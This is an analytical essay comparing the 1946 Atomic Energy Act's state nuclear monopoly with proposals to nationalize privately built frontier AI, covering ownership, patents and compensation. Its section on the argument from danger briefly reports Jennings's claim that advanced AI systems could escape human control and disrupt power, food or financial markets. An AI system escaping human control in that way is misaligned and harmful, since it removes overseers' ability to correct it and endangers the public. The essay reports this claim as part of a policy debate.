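# Nationalizing a Technology the State Built Versus One Private Firms Built: The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Frontier AI

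## How the 1946 Act turned the Manhattan Project into a state monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, gave the United States government a peacetime monopoly over nuclear technology. It created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, transferred to it the plants and laboratories behind the first atomic bombs, and made it a crime for anyone else to own plants of the same kind. Some people now propose that the government take control of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way. However, the government already owned nearly everything it gave the Commission in 1946, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems.

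The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt responded with a federal research programme, and in 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to design and produce the weapon, according to the Department of Energy's short history of itself. Much of the industrial difficulty lay in making the fissionable material, in practice plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and the Army built enormous plants for this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb and tested it on 16 July 1945. By the end of the war the District had plants, laboratories and offices in thirteen states, according to the National Museum of Nuclear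 Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), and many officials expected the hastily built plants to close.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training requires compute, meaning large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and produces model weights, a file of numbers that makes up the working model. People compare this business with the early nuclear programme because both technologies have military and civilian uses, both need very large installations, and governments worry that a rival will get there first. Nobody can predict with much confidence what either technology will lead to. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) acknowledged this about atomic energy in its opening findings, which said that the effect of civilian use on society "cannot now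 be determined" and that any law on it would need revision from time to time.

Nationalization is the transfer of a firm, an asset or a whole industry into state ownership, whether by purchase or by force of law. Expropriation is a narrower term for the state taking property from private owners, with or without payment. Retention means that the state keeps property and operations it already owns. People sometimes blur these terms, as when they say that Congress "nationalized" atomic energy in 1946, but the distinction matters because expropriation creates a former owner who can go to court. In American constitutional law, a government act that counts as seizing private property is called a taking, and the Fifth Amendment then requires just compensation, normally the property's fair market value. Retention creates no former owner, so the government owes no such compensation.

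Congress argued over atomic legislation for the better part of a year, mainly about which part of the state should be in charge. Both camps accepted government ownership. The War Department drafted the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which would have put all later work on atomic energy under the state, perhaps under the armed forces, and left only a little room for nonprofit research. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists opposed it, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support. McMahon introduced his substitute on 20 December 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Engineer District, objected to its weak security provisions, the small role it gave soldiers, and civilian custody of the weapons. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

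### The transfer clause and the handover

In the Act, Congress transferred property the state already owned from the Army to the Commission. It also closed the field to private owners from then on.

In section 9(a) of the Act, Congress directed the President to transfer to the Commission "all interests owned by the United States or any Government agency" in fissionable material, atomic weapons and their parts, and production facilities and their equipment. The transfer also covered technical information, including drawings and specifications, as well as patents, leases, contracts, and laboratories devoted mainly to atomic research. The President could add any other property that the Manhattan Engineer District owned or had in its custody.

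The words "owned by the United States" limited section 9(a) to whatever interest the government already had in a property, so the clause could not transfer a company's factory. The Commission received the buildings the government owned outright, but only the lease on those it rented. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, for example, where the University of California did nuclear research for the project, the government owned certain buildings and equipment but not the laboratory as a whole, and section 9(a) did not affect the university's share.

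Five months passed between Truman's signature and the transfer. He named the five commissioners in late October. (The Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947) gives the date as 28 October in two places and 26 October in a third.) The Act barred them from any other employment, so they needed time to leave their jobs. Secretary of War Robert Patterson agreed that the Army would keep the project running in the meantime. On 12 November they left Washington for Oak Ridge with Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer. They held their first formal meeting the next day and spent about two weeks touring the main sites.

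The commissioners spent December working out the transfer of properties, funds, staff and contracts. They had to settle with the Treasury, the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office how payments would continue without a break. They agreed with the War and Navy Departments that the military would keep operations that were essentially military. They also had to arrange with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for the background checks that the Act required.

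Truman's Executive Order 9816 took effect at midnight on 31 December 1946. Its first paragraph repeats the list in section 9(a) almost word for word. Its second uses the catch-all to transfer everything the District owned or had in its possession, custody or control. If the Secretary of War wanted to keep an item, he had to notify the Commission in writing, and the President would decide if the Commission disagreed. The Commission took over the District's civilian employees and kept its soldiers on loan. Every government agency with affected property had to supply an accounting and an inventory. In a statement preserved by Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, Groves told the project's workers that his active part would end at the same midnight.

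Truman transferred the project's money the same way. He withdrew $506 million from the War Department's accounts for the project, gave $5 million to the FBI and allocated $501 million to the Commission. The Commission immediately committed almost $264 million of its share to the contracts and other obligations it had inherited. No one paid for the plants, because the government was transferring them to itself.

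Very little changed on 1 January. The Commission made Nichols its acting deputy general manager, told the staff to go on working as they had under the Army, and left the Army's security classifications in force. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), by the agency's official historians, describes the establishment of 1947 as little more than the remnants of the military organization and facilities that had produced the first bombs.

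### Who ran the plants

The government owned the plants but did not operate most of them. In its first report, the Atomic Energy Commission listed the principal installations it had received, under the heading "Government-owned facilities", and named an operator for nearly every one.

| Installation | Work in January 1947 | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (59,000 acres): electromagnetic plant | Separating uranium 235 | Tennessee Eastman |
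| Oak Ridge: gaseous diffusion plant | Separating uranium 235 | Carbide & Carbon Chemicals |
| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion plant | Not in operation | None |
| Oak Ridge: Clinton Laboratories | General nuclear research | Monsanto Chemical |
| Hanford, Washington (nearly 400,000 acres) | Producing plutonium | General Electric |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (45,000 acres) | Research, mainly on weapons | University of California |
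| Argonne National Laboratory, Chicago | Nuclear research | University of Chicago |
| Radiation Laboratory, Berkeley (mostly not government-owned) | Nuclear research | University of California |

Three more sites were under construction. General Electric was to run the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, Monsanto the Dayton works in Ohio, and a consortium of nine eastern universities the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island.

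This arrangement is usually called contractor operation. The government owns a plant or laboratory, and a company or university runs it under contract. Just before the handover, the Manhattan Engineer District had more than 5,000 direct employees, soldiers included, while the contractors operating its installations had more than 50,000. So about ten in every eleven people working on these sites worked for a private firm or a university. They kept the same employers after the transfer, and the Commission replaced the Army as the customer.

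The Army had adopted this model because it lacked the people to do otherwise. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025), neither the physicists nor the manufacturing engineers needed for the bomb were on the federal payroll, so the Corps of Engineers managed the project and relied on universities and industry for the rest. W. Kenneth Davis, who directed reactor development at the Commission in the 1950s, wrote in *GOCO History in DOE* that even in wartime it would probably have been nearly impossible to recruit the necessary managers, scientists and engineers if they had been forced to become government employees. ("GOCO" stands for government-owned, contractor-operated.) Davis spent much of his career inside the system, and the alternative was never tried, but his view fits the Commission's decision to keep the contractors when it took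 over.

Congress wrote the model into section 4(c)(2) of the Act, which let the Commission sign or continue contracts for firms to produce fissionable material in plants that the Commission owned. A contractor could not subcontract any of the work without the Commission's authorization, and had to file reports, submit to frequent inspection and obey the Commission's security rules. Under section 10, it also had to agree in writing to keep each of its people away from secret data until the FBI had investigated them and the Commission had cleared them. At least once a year, the President set how much fissionable material was to be produced.

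A Senate committee explained in 1946 that it wanted to reconcile a government monopoly with the country's "traditional free-enterprise system", and that management contracts were a way to bring the skill and experience of American industry into government plants. The Department of Energy's guide quotes that passage along with the working principles that the Commission published in 1951. By then the Commission compared its dealings with its contractors to those between an industrial company and its branch offices. It set the objectives and had full access to information about the work, and the contractor was supposed to use its own initiative in carrying it out. In 1982 the Supreme Court, in a tax case about these contracts, found the relationship virtually impossible to describe in the ordinary legal terms of principal and agent.

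At Hanford, the government owned the land, the reactors and the plutonium throughout, while private companies ran the site under contract. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plants and operated them during the war. It then withdrew, and General Electric took over the operating contract in 1946. DuPont could take its managers with it, but it could not sell the plants because it did not own them.

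Retention is therefore the better word for most of what happened at the end of 1946. According to the Atomic Archive, the Act entrusted the Commission with a monopoly "previously held by its wartime predecessor", and that seems right for the physical plant. Congress did revoke some private patents and take title to any fissionable material in private hands, with compensation in both cases, and companies and foreign scientists had contributed a good deal to the bomb. But the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which were central to the monopoly, had no private owner to buy out.

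### The ban on private entry

Sections 4 to 7 of the Act created a legal monopoly by ruling out privately built plants. Section 9(a) alone would have left the United States with a large state-owned nuclear programme but no such monopoly. The Manhattan Engineer District had run largely on the President's wartime powers, as the commissioners noted in their first report, and a monopoly based on those powers could hardly have lasted long into peacetime. General Electric, Monsanto and Carbide & Carbon all had staff who knew how to run parts of the process. Without sections 4 to 7, one of them might eventually have built its own plant, given enough money and uranium.

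In Section 4, Congress made it unlawful for any person to own facilities for producing fissionable material, or to produce the material outside the section's exceptions, and made the Commission "the exclusive owner" of such facilities. Under the main exception, a laboratory could own equipment useful for research and development if the Commission judged that the equipment could not yield enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Even manufacturing the machinery for a production plant required a licence.

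Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissionable material within the jurisdiction of the United States, including any produced in future. The Commission could add other substances to the category if it determined that they could release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. Researchers and hospitals could borrow fissionable material in amounts too small for a weapon, but could never own it. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to possess or transfer the material without authority, or to import or export it. Congress also forbade anyone to engage "directly or indirectly" in producing it outside the United States, which stopped American companies from building their plants in other countries instead.

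Under the Act, private firms could still mine uranium and thorium, but they needed a licence to transfer the ore once it was out of the ground. Congress reserved deposits on public land for the government, subject to existing claims, and let the Commission buy or requisition supplies elsewhere. The government's exclusive ownership began at the step where ore became material that could be used in a bomb. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, since that step needed the largest and most conspicuous plants.

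Section 6(b) prohibited anyone from making, transferring or acquiring an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. Section 7 covered the remaining uses of atomic energy, including electric power, and allowed licences but made them slow to get. Before the Commission could license any industrial or commercial use, it had to prepare a report on the social, political, economic and international effects of that use. The President sent the report to Congress, and the Commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Except for research, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material along the way. A reactor burning ordinary uranium makes plutonium as it runs, so this rule was enough to keep private companies from owning nuclear power stations until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

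Section 18 defines "person" to include individuals, companies, foreign governments and "the United States or any agency thereof", leaving out only the Commission. The prohibitions therefore bound the Army and the Navy as well. Under section 6, the armed forces could have or make atomic weapons only if the President directed the Commission to deliver them or to authorize the work. Congress had moved the programme out of the War Department, and it made sure the department could not start a second one on its own authority.

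Section 10 treated information similarly. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided could safely be published. The definition did not depend on where the data came from, so a physicist who worked something out in a university office, with no government money, could be holding restricted data. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, as could anyone who broke the bans on plants, materials or weapons with that intent. A wilful breach of those bans without that intent carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

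All this is somewhat at odds with section 1, where Congress listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the aims of the policy. The commissioners took that aim seriously enough to announce, in their first month, that they would consult the utilities and the electrical and chemical manufacturers about industrial uses of atomic energy. They could offer these firms a place in the Commission's research and development programme, but the firms could not own the central part of the nuclear industry.

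The ban meant a lost opportunity for the companies of 1946. None of the firms on the Commission's list owned a production plant to shut or surrender, and those running the government's plants kept their contracts. This largely explains how Congress could forbid private ownership of a whole industry and leave so few owners to compensate. In an industry where private firms had already built the plants, the wording of section 4 would force them to close the plants or hand them over, and they could argue in court that this was a taking.

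## Who built the bomb and who built frontier AI

People who doubt that the United States could nationalize AI on the 1946 pattern usually begin with who built it. *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (Zhang, 2025) responds to the Genesis Mission, a federal campaign to speed up scientific research with AI. President Donald Trump launched the campaign in November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Zhang objects that the federal government once owned the "engine of innovation" and is now a "mere tenant". In the 1940s, Zhang writes, the government seized the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents. In 2025, Trump had to tell the Secretary of Energy to secure access to "proprietary" data sets and to work out policies on who would own the resulting inventions. The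 order also does not guarantee any money.

Other critics of the comparison argue that nuclear research had nothing on the scale of frontier AI's private investors, its tens of thousands of workers, and the large part of the economy that depends on it. The number of workers is a poor argument, since the Manhattan Project's contractors also employed tens of thousands of people, but the other two points are better. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, likewise wrote in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly".

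The contrast between a state-built bomb and privately built AI holds for the plants but is otherwise incomplete. Foreign scientists, private inventors and industrial companies helped build the bomb, and some of them owned property that the government needed. Public money and public universities played a large part in developing AI.

### Foreign science and private industry in the bomb project

The science behind the bomb was at first open and international. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, physicists who had fled the Nazis, explained the result within weeks, and laboratories in several countries soon repeated the experiment. Physicists kept publishing their findings for about another year before those in the United States began to withhold papers. The federal government's first contribution, after Einstein's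 letter to Roosevelt, was $6,000 for research materials at Columbia University.

By then some of the basic methods had private owners. Turchetti (2009), in *A contentious business*, traces several patents from the 1930s, when the commercial interest was in radioactive isotopes for medicine. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley patented the cyclotron, a machine that makes isotopes by firing fast particles at a target, and assigned the patent to the Research Corporation, which funded his work. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome discovered that paraffin slows neutrons and makes them much better at producing isotopes, and the group's patron insisted on a patent immediately. The Dutch company Philips licensed the patent and managed it in fourteen European countries from 1935, while a company run in New York by Fermi's former student Gabriello Giannini held the American and Canadian rights.

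These patents brought in little money before the war, but reactors like those at Hanford later relied on slow neutrons to run. Fermi and his colleagues therefore had a claim on plutonium production before anyone had produced any. Leo Szilard, another refugee physicist, had filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction before the American project began, and WVIA (2008), a public radio station, described his demand for payment as a famous fight. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues applied for reactor patents in 1939, and lawyers were still arguing in 1959 over whether those were valid in the United States.

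In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of nearly pure uranium 235. Earlier estimates had been in tons of natural uranium. A British government committee, code-named MAUD, concluded in the summer of 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade Roosevelt's advisers to commit to a full programme. British scientists later worked at Los Alamos, but this gave Britain no share in the American plants. In section 10 of the 1946 Act, Congress prohibited the exchange of even industrial information on atomic energy with other nations, including allies, until international safeguards were in place.

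Much of the uranium ore came from a Belgian company's mine in the Congo, and more came from Canada. The Canadian government nationalized a private firm for the sake of the bomb when it expropriated Eldorado in 1944. But Eldorado was a mining company, and the U.S. Congress left uranium mining in private hands.

Industrial companies probably contributed more than anyone except the physicists. DuPont agreed to design, build and run the plutonium plants for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because its directors remembered the accusations of war profiteering after the First World War. It also gave up any patent rights from the work. Union Carbide's subsidiary and Tennessee Eastman ran the uranium plants for more ordinary fixed fees. Chrysler made equipment for the gaseous diffusion plant.

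DuPont's engineers insisted on building the first large reactor at Hanford with about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, as a margin of safety. The reactor started up in September 1944 but shut down within hours because a by-product of fission was absorbing neutrons. The extra channels let the operators add enough uranium to overcome the effect. Without them, the plutonium would have come much later, perhaps too late for the war. The government owed this margin to the habitual caution of DuPont's engineers, not to the Army or the universities.

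But DuPont did this with government money, and the government owned the reactor and the rest of Hanford. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, roughly $35 billion at today's prices, and about four-fifths of that went into Oak Ridge and Hanford. If the bomb had failed, the taxpayers would have lost nearly all of the money and the contractors very little. Zhang's "hired the scientists" is too simple, since most of the people on the project worked for a company or a university, but Zhang is right about who paid and who owned what the money bought.

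The land came from private owners, and the Army bought most of it compulsorily, through condemnation. About 3,000 people had to leave the Oak Ridge site and about 1,500 the Hanford site, some with only weeks to pack. Many thought the Army's price too low, and some Hanford owners won more in court. The Army also acquired a private boys' school at Los Alamos. These takings were real and painful, but the people who lost property were farmers, fruit growers and a school. The government valued their land as land and did not have to price a working nuclear business.

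### What Congress took in 1946, and what it paid

Patents were the only thing private owners held in the nuclear business that the government could not simply build for itself. During the war, officials tried to prevent this problem by writing government control of patents into research contracts. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which funded most wartime science, used two standard patent clauses (Picker 2014). Under the short form, the government could decide whether to patent an invention and how to control the rights. Under the long form, the university or company could pursue its own patent, and the government received a free licence for military purposes. Both forms covered work done at public expense, so ownership of an invention depended on the terms of the contract and not just on who paid for the work.

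The Manhattan Project's patent office did much more than collect the rights these clauses gave it. According to Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents*, it logged more than 5,600 inventions and prepared some 2,100 patent applications between 1942 and the end of 1946. It filed them in secret, under a rule that let the Patent Office hold an application without issuing a patent. The applications covered 493 classes of technology, from uranium ore to the finished bomb. Officials worried that scientists with patents might use them to influence how the government used the weapon, and that a private inventor or a foreigner might file first. The article *Patenting the bomb* describes the programme as an ad hoc attempt at legal control. That seems fair, because nobody in 1942 knew what law would govern the bomb after the war, and lawyers understood patents.

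So by 1946 the government already had rights over most of what its contractors had invented. Section 11 of the Act dealt with the rest. Congress revoked every existing patent on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and barred new ones. Anyone who later made such an invention had to report it to the Commission, generally within sixty days, and could apply for an award, which the Commission could refuse. If an invention also had other uses, the owner kept the patent, but it no longer covered those two purposes or nuclear research.

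Congress promised just compensation for the rights it revoked. In Section 5(a)(2), it made the same promise to anyone who owned fissionable material when the Act took effect, or who lawfully produced some later in privately financed research. Those owners can't have had much, because only the Army's plants had made plutonium or enriched uranium in quantity.

Section 5(a)(5) is more relevant to AI. It authorized the Commission to "take, requisition, or condemn" interests in facilities for producing fissionable material, along with the land under them, and also required just compensation for these. The clause had almost nothing to apply to in 1946, but it shows that Congress thought the Commission should be able to take a private production plant if one existed, and should have to pay for it.

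Under Section 13, the Commission set the compensation for property it took. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it and could sue for the rest. For patents, the Commission set up a Patent Compensation Board from among its own employees. The Board had to consider how useful and important the invention was and how far federally financed research had contributed to it, and it could also consider what the invention had cost its owner. Public research money was thus a reason to pay an owner less, but it did not make a private patent public.

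Fermi's group was not paid until 1953, when the Commission gave it $300,000 for partly revoking its patent and for the government's unlicensed use of the patent since the Manhattan Project, according to Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953). *Slow Neutrons*, a history of the patent, calls the acquisition "slow and bargained". *Incentives & Awards*, a federal study of patent policy from about 1976, reports that the Board had decided 29 of the 38 cases that came before it in its first thirty years. The median case took three years and four months, and one took eighteen years. Four of the claims concerned reactors and enriched uranium on which the government had spent billions of dollars. They included claims for John Dunning and Eugene Booth's basic patents on gaseous diffusion, and the government settled all four for less than $1 million in total.

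Even if the Fermi payment was separate from those four, the total is under $1.3 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. That total doesn't include every case the Board decided, so the government paid somewhat more overall. But nothing in the record suggests that the private stake in the bomb, measured by what the government paid for it, was more than a tiny fraction of the nuclear budget.

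It is hard to know whether the $300,000 the government paid was what the patents were worth, because the Act had eliminated every other buyer. Turchetti explains that the owner of a patent on isotope production could no longer trade it freely and could only claim compensation from an agency with the power to seize it. Turchetti also searched patent records for the phrase "isotope production" and found no American patent of that description before 1974. The search would have missed patents that used other words, but the result fits his view that inventors had lost much of their reason to file.

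Private owners did have a stake in 1946, and Congress took it. They mostly owned legal rights over ideas, and the government could use those ideas without the owners' help. It built the reactors at Hanford before it settled with Fermi's group.

### Who paid for frontier AI

In AI, private companies own the equivalents of Oak Ridge, Hanford and the patents. Companies trained all of the leading systems in use in 2026. Academic groups released most of the significant models until about 2014, but Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributes nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60 per cent in 2023. The list of notable models depends on its compilers' judgement and includes many well short of the frontier, so industry's share of frontier models is presumably even higher.

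Ownership of computing power has moved the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the clusters' computing power in 2019 and about 80 per cent by 2025, when governments and universities together had less than a fifth. The data set is incomplete because some companies and countries conceal their clusters, but the gaps would have to be very large to reverse this result.

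Some public institutions do build AI models. Swiss public universities released one called Apertus in 2025 for anyone to use, but it doesn't compete with the leading private systems. The American government has very large supercomputers at the Department of Energy's laboratories, but they mostly do other work. No agency has anything like the Manhattan Engineer District's plants, which in 1946 were the only working ones of their kind in the country.

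The sums are also far larger. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that financiers plan to put about $700 billion into the industry in 2026, roughly twenty times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project at today's prices. Not all of it would pay for frontier models, because the same data centres serve ordinary business customers. The money comes from the profits of large technology companies, investors who buy shares in the developers, lenders, and, increasingly, people who pay to use the models.

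OpenAI and Anthropic were founded by developers who feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI if nobody restrained them, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026). OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it found that donations would not cover the compute it wanted, it created a company that could take investment, and it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Its founders might conceivably have gone to the government for the money instead. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that building artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work) "might be better" as a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely at present, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize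 the AI Industry*.

Investors accepted the risk of losing their money, and several have so far lost a good deal. Fortune (2026) cites internal OpenAI documents that project $44 billion of losses between 2023 and 2029. In 2025, Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from its operations on revenue of $3.2 billion. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'* that under the original bargain of the AI boom, private investors would help pay for it and take on the risk, and private companies would own the breakthroughs, at least at first. In the Manhattan Project, the government took the risk and kept the plants.

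Private investors have not financed the industry entirely on their own. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists existing federal support, including direct investment in AI companies, tax subsidies and credits for data centres, and help in selling to foreign governments. The institute calls this a bailout that has already begun. "Bailout" is a strong word for an industry that private money still largely finances, but the support has a real cost to the public. Jacobin argues that if the boom collapses and taxpayers rescue the companies, taxpayers should end up owning them. The state would then have paid, and the objection from origins would lose much of its force. Unless that happens, investors have the better claim to have carried the risk.

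### Public research and public data

The ideas behind frontier AI relied much more on public funding than the companies did. From the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded the first large AI laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The National Science Foundation supported a great deal of later university work. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern neural networks, spent most of his career at the University of Toronto. Canadian public research funds supported him through years when few companies were interested. In 2012 Hinton and two students there built a network that beat every rival at recognising images, on a test set assembled by university researchers in the United States. Google bought the three researchers' tiny company the following year.

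Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company that worked with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, relied partly on this history when he called for nationalization in 2023. In an essay first published by Politico and reprinted as Portside's *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, he wrote that the large technology companies had built on seven decades of taxpayer-funded AI research to reach valuations in the trillions. He is right that they built on public research, and the public contribution is larger the further back one goes. But Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and the companies also did the expensive later work of learning how to train such models on enormous amounts of data.

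However, the government does not automatically own the results of research it pays for. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets a university or small business keep the title to an invention it made with federal money, and later presidents extended much the same policy to large companies. The government gets a free, non-exclusive licence for its own purposes. Under a "march-in" right, the funding agency can also order further licences in limited circumstances, such as when the owner is not trying to bring the invention into use. No agency used that right in the Act's first forty years. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the Supreme Court held that under the Act, a federally funded invention still belongs initially to its inventor.

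Google grew out of research of this kind. Larry Page developed PageRank, Google's first method for ranking web pages, as a Stanford doctoral student on a project supported by the National Science Foundation. Stanford owned the patent and licensed it to Google in return for shares, which the university later sold for about $336 million. The federal government received a licence to the patent but no shares.

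Congress has previously made the opposite choice to Bayh-Dole. *Incentives & Awards* records that the 1954 Act gave the government ownership of inventions made under the Commission's contracts unless the Commission waived it. Congress could put similar terms into future AI grants. But it cannot easily add them to grants that ended decades ago, and most of the research from those grants was never anyone's property. Scientists published their methods, and anyone could use them. Funding an openly published algorithm gives a government no more right to the models built with it than any other reader of the paper has.

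The stronger popular version of the claim is about data. Senator Bernie Sanders relies on it to argue that the public should own half the stock of the largest AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he writes that AI is built on "our collective intelligence", by which he means books, songs, journalism, computer code, conversations and much else, and that the companies mostly took it without permission or payment. He quotes Altman's description of the training material as the "learnings of humanity". Jacobin's article opens more bluntly with "The public built AI — we should own it".

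A language model learns from text that an enormous number of people wrote, and it would be useless without that text. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argues that "influence does not create ownership", and that living in a world full of earlier inventions does not put every new company in the public's debt. That seems right for general knowledge, since a novelist who has read Dickens owes nothing to Dickens's heirs. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint about copying, because a company that copied protected books without permission may have broken the law, regardless of what influenced it.

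Even then, the author is the person with a legal claim. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books it had downloaded. The judge in that case had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission. Other courts may decide differently, but a ruling for authors would give them damages or licence fees. It wouldn't transfer their claims to the government, let alone give it title to a company's data centres and model weights.

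Sanders compares AI to oil and cites the funds that Norway and Alaska built from oil revenue, but the comparison is weaker than he suggests. The Norwegian state owned the oil under its seabed and Alaska owned the mineral rights on state land, so each could set the price of access before any company pumped the oil. Congress treated uranium the same way in 1946 when it reserved the deposits on public land for the government. No law gave the government a similar title to everything people had written online, and the government set no terms before AI companies collected that writing.

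People can still reasonably think that an industry built on public research and everyone's writing should pay more back in taxes or shares, and Sanders's proposal is an attempt at that. Congress followed a similar idea in 1946 when it told the Commission to consider federal research funding when pricing a patent. But the public contribution to AI doesn't put the state in the position it was in with Oak Ridge and Hanford, where it could keep the plants because it already owned them.

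### The argument from danger

People who want the state to take over AI can accept all of this and still argue that Congress created the nuclear monopoly because the bomb was too dangerous for private hands. On their view, the government's ownership of the plants only made the monopoly easier to create. If AI is similarly dangerous, who built it should not matter much.

The text of the Act is good evidence for this reading. In section 1, Congress called the military significance of the bomb "evident" and made every other aim of the policy subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The section does not mention who paid for the Manhattan Project. Congress also claimed more than the government had paid for, including any fissionable material a private laboratory might make with its own money. It would have had little reason to do so if its aim had been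 to protect the taxpayers' investment.

By 1954, according to *Incentives & Awards*, the fear that someone would privately develop atomic weapons had abated. That year, Congress narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful solely in a weapon and opened the way for private companies to own reactors. The bomb's origin as a government project had not changed, so here too the law seems to have followed Congress's view of the danger and its hopes for a civilian nuclear industry rather than who had built the technology.

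Jennings makes the modern version of the argument. He says that even the engineers who build advanced AI systems do not understand how they work, and that such systems could escape human control and disrupt power supplies, food or financial markets. He rejects a pause in development, a free market and ordinary regulation. Leaving AI to the technology companies, in his view, would be like "Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse". He proposes a federal commission to take control of the most advanced models, which he calls the Truman option. Tanglao (2024), in *To Whom Does the World Belong*, quotes a Boston Review essay in which Alexander Hartley takes up Jennings's comparison and asks whether private companies should hold patents on a technology this powerful. Congress decided in section 11 of the 1946 Act that they should not hold patents on inventions useful only in making bombs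 or their materials.

The Westinghouse line is effective, but Truman entrusted much of the nuclear weapons business to companies like Westinghouse. General Electric made the plutonium at Hanford, and in 1949 Truman personally asked the telephone company AT&T to run the Sandia laboratory, which engineered the weapons. He did not let these companies own the material or decide what happened to it. The 1946 precedent therefore supports public ownership and public control over the most dangerous steps, with private firms doing much of the work. It offers less support for the idea that companies can't be trusted near dangerous technology.

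Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, goes further than Jennings. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. It cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Ackerman's follow-up essay, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), says that the issue is sovereignty and that the owners should get nothing.

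Ackerman also admits that outsiders can't tell whether the people inside these companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and he wonders if it might be both. That uncertainty is a problem for his comparison. By 1946 the bomb had destroyed two cities, so Congress didn't have to take a physicist's word for what it could do. AI systems have done nothing on that scale. The case for treating them as weapons depends heavily on forecasts, many of them from people whose companies gain when others think their products are powerful. Hubinger's estimate may be right, and if it is even close, waiting for the equivalent of Hiroshima would be a terrible policy. But if Congress acted on that estimate, it would be relying on much more disputed evidence than it had in 1946.

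Dangerous uses of AI are also harder to separate from ordinary ones than those of nuclear material were. In 1946 Congress could base its controls on plutonium and enriched uranium, which had one overwhelming use and only a few other promising ones. The same AI model that might help someone attack a power grid also writes software for the company that runs the grid. Private companies make many other technologies essential to war, including explosives, steel, jet engines and electricity, and governments protect their military advantage by keeping the last few steps secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state came to control. The two sides of this argument probably disagree mainly about whether advanced AI resembles plutonium or electricity, and the origins of the companies won't settle that. The comparison with plutonium would be much stronger if a single model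 could design weapons or run a cyberwar more or less on its own than if every dangerous use required a lot of extra equipment and expertise.

A 2023 opinion article in The Hill makes a different objection to proposals like Jennings's. It argues that the worries about AI may be legitimate, but that state ownership would repeat mistakes that have stifled innovation in the past. This is an objection only to state ownership, and it leaves the danger argument intact as a reason to do something. Someone who shared Hubinger's fears might also regard slower innovation as part of the benefit.

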